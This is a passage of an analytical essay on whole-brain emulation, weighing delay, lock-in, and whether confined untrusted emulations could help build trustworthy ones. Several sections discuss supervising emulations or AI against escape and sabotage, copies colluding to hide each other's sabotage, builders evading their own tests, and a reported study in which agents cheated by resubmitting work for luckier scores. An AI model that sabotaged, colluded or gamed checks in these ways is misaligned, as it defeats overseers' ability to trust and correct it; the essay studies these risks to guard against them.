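Some philosophers have proposed much longer waits before humanity makes irreversible decisions. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes a description of the "long reflection" as a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilisation works out what is ultimately of value. Civilisation would wait for the answer before deciding whether to spread to the stars. *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?* attributes the proposal to MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord, and says the period could last from centuries to millions of years.

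This could answer Dai's worry that emulations would act before they knew what they should value, but only if the peace lasted. Keeping the total risk from rivals below 10 per cent over 10,000 years would require an annual risk of about one in 100,000. Supporters of the idea therefore place the long reflection after humanity has made itself secure against catastrophe. *Long reflection* raises the objection that it may not make sense to divide the future into these two stages. Becoming secure might require permanent choices on questions that the reflection is supposed to answer, such as who governs, what research people may do and how closely the authorities may watch them.

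A long reflection would also need strong limits on people who did not want to wait, who might try to found a settlement, copy themselves or stop reflecting. If the authorities can prevent all of this for thousands of years, people's freedom depends on the authorities' good character, just as an emulation's freedom depends on its keeper's.

### How lock-in affects both arguments

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that human-level AI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values and build institutions that pursued them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The paper points out that people could also do this by preserving whole human minds as emulations and asking them about each new decision, whereas later readers of a written constitution have to argue about what its writers meant.

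Computers could keep such a mind unchanged for a very long time. Suppose three machines each store a copy of its saved state, and each copy has a one in a thousand chance of damage on any day, independently of the others. Every night the machines compare their copies and replace any that differs from the majority. Two copies would be damaged on the same day about once in 900 years. With seven machines, a majority would be damaged on the same day about once in 78 million years.

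Later emulations could know more without being able to change course, which weakens the argument for releasing emulations now. An emulated ruler could restart from the same saved state every month, with a summary of recent events, and never grow old or change its mind. Human tyrannies have often weakened when the tyrant died, but a ruler restarted this way would not die. A whole society could restart its citizens in the same way but keep the results of their research, so its technology would improve while its values stayed the same.

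An uncontrolled release could also lead to lock-in even without a ruler. If nobody can enforce limits, competition continues even if most emulations want it to stop. Space settlement could make the competition permanent. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* quotes Anthony DiGiovanni's warning that settlers who leave before much moral reflection may be too far apart to coordinate later. A message to the nearest star and back takes more than eight years, which emulations running at 100 times human speed would experience as more than 800 years.

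Waiting also risks lock-in, because somebody has to stop every rival from releasing emulations. Bostrom and colleagues say that preventing a catastrophic failure of coordination over AI might require a singleton, intensive worldwide surveillance, or strict suppression of dangerous knowledge. A body with those powers over emulation could keep them after a good test existed. If it also controlled the only legal emulations, it would have a large workforce that nobody else could match, and a strong interest in finding that emulations were not ready for release. Its members could also emulate themselves and stay in office indefinitely.

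### When leaving the decision to others is irreversible

Delaying the release of emulations means permanently losing whatever they would have done in the meantime. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* suggests treating reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on whether the effects of a choice would fade by themselves and whether people could deliberately undo them. By that standard, a short confinement is much more reversible than an uncontrolled release.

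Some people have more to lose from delay than others. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who hope superintelligent AI will save their lives may care a great deal about how soon it arrives. People who hope to survive as emulations are in a similar position. But delaying the release of emulations does not require delaying scanning. A project could scan dying volunteers, store the scans securely and run them once it is safe. A ban on scanning would be irreversible for these people, whereas stored scans could still be run after a ban on uncontrolled release ended.

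Leaving a decision to later generations is itself irreversible if it removes one of their options or determines who they will be. Releasing emulations without controls usually does both, because it removes the option of confining them and puts their successors in a position to decide. Waiting removes an option if a rival acts first, or if the delay lets some group gain an unbreakable monopoly. If the people in charge can choose all their successors, or use copies of themselves as successors, waiting determines who will decide.

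Those who favour waiting can guard against some of this. They could make the ban on release expire unless several independent governments renewed it, let only people who do not profit from the emulations' work review it, and forbid any official to serve as an emulation. An article in Prospect, a British magazine, supports MacAskill's similar answer to lock-in, which is to protect a society's ability to improve its moral views rather than fix any particular view in place. But an expiry date would put pressure on the reviewers to release emulations before a good test existed. A shorter wait would be safer, which is one reason to ask whether confined emulations that nobody yet trusts could help develop the test.

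## Whether untrustworthy emulations can build trustworthy ones

Shulman proposed in 2012 that confined emulations could do the research that would make their confinement unnecessary. He feared that laboratories would learn to make productive emulations before they could make stable and humane ones, because the first emulations would probably rely on incomplete data and trial-and-error repairs. A business or government that waited for better ones could lose "an enormous competitive advantage", and the longer the wait, the more likely someone would use untrustworthy emulations on a large scale. Flawed emulations might shorten the wait by doing the research, while people supervised them to prevent escape or sabotage.

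Shulman presented the idea in a talk, and the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford University, released a video of it (*2012 Winter Intelligence Conference videos available*). The only written version seems to be an abstract. In it, Shulman mentions tools for supervising emulations but does not describe them, and he expects a large speed-up but does not estimate its size.

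### How much time supervised emulations could save

Shulman points out that trustworthy emulations on hardware 100 times faster than a brain could do a human team's work about 100 times as quickly. Untrusted emulations would have to keep stopping for people to check what they had done. If a share h of the work must go at human pace and the emulations do the rest 100 times faster, the project speeds up by a factor of

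1/(h + (1 − h)/100).

The table applies this to a project that would take people ten years. The last column uses the earlier example in which a rival has a 3 per cent chance each year of releasing its own emulations.

| Share of work at human pace | Speed-up | Length of the project | Chance that a rival acts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 times | 5 weeks | 0.3% |
| 1% | 50 times | 10 weeks | 0.6% |
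| 5% | 17 times | 7 months | 2% |
| 20% | 5 times | 25 months | 6% |
| 50% | 2 times | 5 years | 14% |
| All | None | 10 years | 26% |

Using emulations would save years even under heavy supervision. In the earlier example, waiting for a good test was worthwhile only if the chance of a rival acting first stayed below about 10 per cent. That chance would be far higher if a human team took ten years to develop the test, but well below the limit if emulations did the work and only a fifth of it went at human pace.

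However, the emulations might escape or sabotage the work. Using them at that level of supervision is safer than ten years of human research only if the chance of escape or sabotage is below about 21 per cent, assuming an escape would be as bad as a rival's release. A rival could also use untrusted emulations unsupervised and finish in five weeks. The supervised project would need a head start of about six months to finish first if 5 per cent of its work went at human pace, or two years if 20 per cent did.

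Faster computers would do little to close this gap. If 5 per cent of the work goes at human pace, the speed-up can never exceed 20 times, and running the emulations 1,000 times faster than people instead of 100 raises the speed-up only from 17 times to just under 20. Extra supervisors could help more. If a fifth of the project goes at human pace, it takes 25 months, with two years of checking by people and one month of research by emulations. Four teams checking different parts at the same time could cut the two years to six months and finish the whole project in seven.

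Things other than supervision also slow the work. Shulman mentions the time that other computer programs take to run, and biological experiments cause delays too. An experiment on how a mouse's neurons change over a month takes a month, however fast the experimenter thinks. If such delays hold 5 per cent of the work to ordinary speed, on top of the 5 per cent for supervision, the speed-up falls from 17 times to 9.

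The volume of work is another difficulty. A hundred emulations running at 100 times human speed produce 10,000 years of work in a calendar year. If reading a piece of work takes a tenth as long as producing it, reading everything would occupy 1,000 people full time. Fifty people could read one piece in 20. That would expose general carelessness, since if 5 per cent of the pieces were faulty, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one. But the readers would miss a single act of sabotage 19 times out of 20. Guarding against sabotage therefore takes far more supervision than guarding only against carelessness.

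### Which work people can check

Supervisors can delegate more work to untrusted emulations when they can check the results against something the emulations do not control. For example, a laboratory can test a neuron model against fresh recordings from living tissue, but it has no such standard for a new emulation's motives.

| Task | What people can compare the result with | What they could still miss |
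|---|---|---|
| Tracing neurons in the scan | Expert tracings of randomly chosen samples | Rare errors outside the samples |
| Modelling how a type of neuron responds | New recordings that the modellers have not seen | Differences between that tissue and the original's brain |
| Making the emulator run faster | The old software's output from the same saved state and inputs | A difference that appears only in a situation nobody tried |
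| Restoring memory and personality | Records, and people who knew the original | Whatever left no record |
| Giving the new emulation good motives | Its behaviour in staged situations | How it would behave with real power |
| Judging that release would be safe | Nothing until after the release | A mistake that nobody can reverse |

The hardest tasks would take up most of the supervisors' time. Suppose that four fifths of a ten-year project is easy to check and only 2 per cent of that part has to be done at human pace, compared with half of the remaining fifth. The project would take 15 months, and the hard fifth would account for 86 per cent of the human-paced work. A more cautious project could leave the hard fifth entirely to people. It would take 27 months, a year longer but still far less than ten years. This is probably the most defensible form of Shulman's proposal, since untrusted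 emulations would improve the copying process and people would judge the minds it produced.

Nobody can try this with emulations yet, but Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested something similar with AI agents, which tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in other AI models, including deception and power seeking. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about half an hour and checked the model's scores on three to five public tests. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a separate program also gave each trained model a test that the agents did not know about. For all ten problems, the top-scoring method improved results on the hidden test, and the methods chosen for further trials also worked on models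 up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the problems, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods, and the agents' best method beat the best human one every time. On deception, Anthropic, which makes the agents' underlying model, reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score and the researchers 20 per cent. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. In another trial, a weaker model chose training data for an early version of a stronger one and raised its score to 65 per cent, close to the 72 per cent of the version that Anthropic released. Monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting unchanged work in the hope of a luckier score. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to problems that tests cannot measure, and that these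 agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, as a hostile emulation might.

### Testing a copy in small pieces

Much of the work that can be checked concerns small parts of the brain, and a mind can go wrong even when every part seems right. In *Faithful simulation*, Yudkowsky (2016) considers how people could get a powerful AI to scan someone's brain and run an emulation that was not insane. He worries that a tiny but consistent error in the model of serotonin could turn the person into a psychopath. If every simulated synapse released slightly too much serotonin, each error might look harmless, but they would all push the mind in the same direction.

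Statistics can reveal some errors of this kind. If serotonin release naturally varies by 5 per cent from one synapse to another, nobody could spot a 1 per cent excess at a single synapse. Averaging over 10,000 synapses reduces the uncertainty to 0.05 per cent, which makes the excess obvious. But testers have to know which quantity to average, and a brain has far more quantities that might matter than anyone could list.

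Yudkowsky would like a test that works on something as small as two interacting cortical columns, which are narrow cylinders of neurons, because testing whole brains might mean creating millions of people and deleting each one ten seconds later. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggests in a comment on the proposal that one AI could build the model while an equally capable one tried to distinguish the model from the real system by comparing their inputs and outputs. If the second AI usually failed, the model would probably be good enough.

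Yudkowsky (2016) replied that this was promising but could fail in several ways. Differences too small to notice in a column might add up to an 80 per cent chance of schizophrenia in a whole brain. The AI doing the judging might always detect some difference, and so reject good copies along with bad ones. Or the system might find ways to avoid detecting inconvenient differences. Honest builders would face the first two problems too, but the third is a particular reason not to let an untrusted builder run its own tests.

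Tests of a whole emulation can examine its motives more directly. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how testers could hold thousands of conversations with copies of one emulated person, put some under stress, let others live for years in different surroundings, and watch their brain activity for signs of lying. The paper suggests that the tests would give an excellent understanding of the person's goals, but warns that some would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds.

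The method works best when the testers are at least as clever as the emulation, because they can recognise anything that would reveal the test. It also requires brain signals that mean the same thing in the emulation as in a healthy person. A badly altered emulation might be calm when it lied and anxious when it told the truth. Testers could therefore learn much more from a faithful copy of a person than from the damaged emulations that helped to build it.

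### Why a flawed maker can produce a sound mind

An untrustworthy builder can make a trustworthy product, just as a dishonest bricklayer can build a straight wall, which the buyer can check with a spirit level. Emulations have the further advantage that most of what matters in the finished mind comes from the scan. Researchers who improve the neuron models can reproduce the mechanism that made the original person kind without understanding or feeling kindness themselves. Designing a kind mind from scratch would depend much more on the designers' own idea of kindness.

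Many flaws would also have little effect on the work. An emulation that cannot form lasting memories could trace neurons for a day and then restart from its saved state. One that flies into a rage with strangers might still write excellent image-processing software. The project could give each emulation tasks that its faults were unlikely to spoil.

Whether better research can produce a trustworthy emulation depends on what was wrong with the first one:

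| Source of the fault | Would better research remove it? |
|---|---|
| Crude models of neurons | Probably, by applying better models to the same scan |
| Errors in tracing | Often, if the images are clear enough to trace again |
| Something the scan did not record | Only if other measurements allow a good estimate |
| Alterations made to improve output | Yes, if the project still has the unaltered scan |
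| The original's bad character | No, because a more faithful copy would reproduce it |

In the last case the project would have to scan someone else. The flawed emulations could still help, because most of the tools they developed would work on any human brain. If a scan destroyed the original's brain without recording something essential, the tools might come too late for that person but let the project make a much better copy of the next volunteer.

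### Hidden defects, shared blind spots and collusion

The comparison with bricklaying fails when the buyer cannot check what matters. A buyer using a spirit level cannot tell whether the bricklayer left out the metal ties that hold the wall to the house. Similarly, an emulation that wanted its successors to share its aims could build those aims into them while producing work that was correct in every respect the supervisors measured.

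Serious defects could also survive without any sabotage. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the British government's AI Security Institute argue that AI safety research agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Most of their reasoning would also apply to emulations that a laboratory had altered by trial and error, keeping the versions whose work its reviewers liked.

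For example, two emulations might each get 10 per cent of their results wrong. Reviewers might catch 90 per cent of the first one's mistakes but only half of the second's, because the second writes more convincingly. The first would have 91 per cent of its work accepted and the second 95 per cent, so the laboratory would make more copies of the second. The share of accepted results that are wrong would then rise from about 1 per cent to about 5 per cent, although the reviewers would seem to be getting better work.

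An emulation that doesn't recognize its own defect can pass it on to the emulations it builds. Suppose repeated alterations have left an emulation without fear. It builds a faithful copy of a normal person, sees that the copy hesitates before dangerous actions, and mistakes the hesitation for a fault. It then adjusts the neuron models until the copy is as reckless as itself, and sincerely reports an improvement. Supervisors could prevent this by requiring every change to bring the model closer to biological measurements, whether or not the maker thinks the result behaves better.

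Shared assumptions can make the evidence for an emulation's safety look much stronger than it is. If ten independent tests each had a one in ten chance of passing a dangerous emulation, all ten would pass it only once in ten billion times. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that all ten rely on the same mistaken theory and are therefore worthless, the chance that they all pass it is about 5 per cent. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI agents with the same training are likely to make related mistakes. Copies of one emulation would have even more in common.

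Copies might also protect one another deliberately. A checker from one of the superorganisms that Shulman described in 2010 might not report another member's sabotage. Copies of an ordinary, fairly selfish person might be less united. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that copies of a human brain could come into conflict because each would pursue its own happiness. One copy might report another to get better conditions for itself.

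A project should not rely on either prediction. It could use emulations of unrelated people to check one another, but humans would still need to make the final checks, because the emulations might all want to be free. Majority votes among copies can correct random errors, but not an aim that all the copies share.

### Trust across many generations

A project that made one trustworthy emulation would probably use it to help build faster or cleverer ones. If each new generation has a 98 per cent chance of preserving its predecessor's trustworthiness, and nobody corrects the failures, the chance that the latest one is still trustworthy after n generations is 0.98^n, which is 82 per cent after ten generations and 36 per cent after fifty.

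Shulman's proposal needs a different kind of first step, because the earliest emulations have no trustworthiness to preserve. Trustworthiness has to come from the scan and from human checks. If that first step succeeds nine times out of ten, the chance that every step succeeds is 74 per cent with ten further steps and 33 per cent with fifty.

The following table leaves out this first step and compares ways to preserve trustworthiness once a project has it. In the rows with checks, the project discards any emulation that fails a check and repeats the step.

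| Arrangement | Still trustworthy after 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody corrects failures | 82% | 36% |
| One check that catches 90 per cent of failures | 98% | 90% |
| Two independent checks of that quality | 99.8% | 99% |
| Two such checks, both blind to the same 5 per cent of failures | 99% | 95% |
| At each step, outsiders have a one in five chance of replacing an untrustworthy generation with a trustworthy one | 92% | 91% |
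| Each generation comes directly from the original scan | 98% | 98% |

One good check makes an enormous difference over fifty steps. A second check adds much less if it misses the same errors as the first, so it is better done by people who use different methods and have no stake in the result.

The outsiders who replace bad generations seem to do well even though they usually miss them at first, but their figure measures only how likely the emulations are to be trustworthy at a given moment. There is still a 64 per cent chance that at least one of the fifty steps goes wrong, and an untrustworthy generation survives for five steps on average before anyone replaces it. If it could escape or shut out the inspectors in that time, the outsiders would not get to replace it.

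Bowkis and colleagues raise the same difficulty about successive generations of AI. Scientists have often corrected their mistakes by continuing to experiment. In the nineteenth century, many physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, and gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. Physicists could be wrong about the ether for decades without disaster, but a project that wrongly trusted a powerful emulation might have no chance to correct its mistake.

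Making each emulation directly from the original scan prevents errors from building up, because even the fiftieth emulation is one step from the original instead of fifty. The software that turns the scan into a mind would still come partly from earlier generations, so outsiders would have to check it each time. Checking this software is easier than judging a mind's motives, because outsiders can compare its output with biological data.

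The project must also keep the scan. At the resolution that most participants in the Oxford workshop favoured, a central nervous system of 1,400 cubic centimetres contains about 10^21 image points. At one byte each, these would take up a billion terabytes before compression. A laboratory would be tempted to delete the images and keep only the traced model, but later researchers could not then correct mistakes in the tracing. Keeping the preserved tissue might be cheaper, provided it survived the imaging.

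A new emulation made from the original would know nothing of what previous generations had learned and would be no cleverer than the original, so it might be more useful as a judge than as a researcher. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests letting less-informed versions of a mind question more experienced ones. Several fresh copies could hear the same evidence in different orders and compare their conclusions. If their verdicts depended on the order, the supervisors would know not to rely on them. This works less well as the gap in ability grows, because a much cleverer emulation might persuade every fresh copy of something false.

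### Emulations as a platform for safe AI

In the talk on her joint work with Shulman, Salamon considers what people could do with emulations that were already reasonably trustworthy. Like Bostrom, she expects advanced AI to follow emulations, unless someone permanently stops the research. The lasting outcomes she considers are a controlled intelligence explosion, an uncontrolled one, totalitarian rule and human extinction. She thinks developing emulations first would probably improve the chance of a good outcome.

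Her main reason is that emulations could turn a short lead into a long one. The United States built a nuclear bomb four years before any other country. If the leading emulation project had a similar advantage and could run its emulations 1,000 times faster than people, the emulations would have 4,000 years to work on making AI safe before a rival caught up. The leader would then have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

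Supervision would reduce those 4,000 years of research. If it held just a thousandth of the work to human pace, four calendar years would yield the equivalent of about 2,000 years of research. At 1 per cent they would yield about 360 years, and at 5 per cent less than 80. Eighty years of safety research would still be very valuable, but only a project that trusted its emulations almost completely could get thousands of years. The project's lead might also be shorter than it seemed. Spies inside the American bomb project helped the Soviet Union, and a rival that stole a saved state and the emulator software would catch up much faster than one that stole blueprints.

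Salamon thinks people could prepare many of the safety measures before the technology arrived, since emulations would resemble people and so be more predictable than an unfamiliar AI. A project could test an emulation repeatedly from the same saved state, then give it a narrow, carefully chosen role. The organisation might then behave more predictably than any of its members. She compares this to the Panopticon, a prison designed so that a guard could watch any inmate at any time. She acknowledges that the idea is dystopian and that moral objections might prevent anyone from building it.

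Emulations might have some advantages even without such close control. They could live indefinitely, so they might take a longer view and be less willing to gamble. They would also have seen one radical change in technology already, so they might take the dangers of the next more seriously. But these advantages depend on the emulations' attitudes, and both the choice of volunteers and later competition could favour minds that take more risks.

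Fast emulations would also experience computers as very slow. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would wait 11 months of its own time for a program that took eight hours to run. It would have time to study an AI experiment while the experiment was still running. Salamon mentions Yudkowsky's joke that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months as computers improve. For emulations, the required IQ would stop falling, because they would speed up along with their computers.

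The same slowness would hold back their research. In four calendar years, the emulations would have 4,000 years to think but only four years of results from any computer program they could not speed up. The extra thinking time should help with mathematics and planning experiments. It would help less with the kind of safety research that Chen and colleagues automated, where progress came from training one model after another and measuring the results.

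Salamon is least sure that anyone could make emulations arrive before advanced AI. She thinks the pace of hardware development is hard to influence, but that laboratories could automate more brain imaging and funders could spend more on neuroscience, which she considers the most likely bottleneck. Such efforts would also speed up brain-like AI, and she does not know which they would speed up more. She concludes only that trying to speed up emulation is "at least worth investigating".

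She also mentions that a partly controlled AI could develop emulations, which would then help to build a more advanced AI. Shulman later took up a similar idea in *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'* (2023), where he says that emulation seems relatively promising to attempt with early advanced AI. This order of events now looks much more likely than the one in his original proposal.

The untrusted maker would then be an AI instead of a damaged copy of a person. Much of the reasoning would stay the same, since the new emulation's character would still come from the scan and people could still compare neuron models with living tissue. The project would no longer have to confine a suffering human mind, although the AI might have interests of its own. But supervisors would know less about how the AI was likely to go wrong. If it were much cleverer than they were, they would have to judge the emulation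 by tests that the AI understood better than they did.
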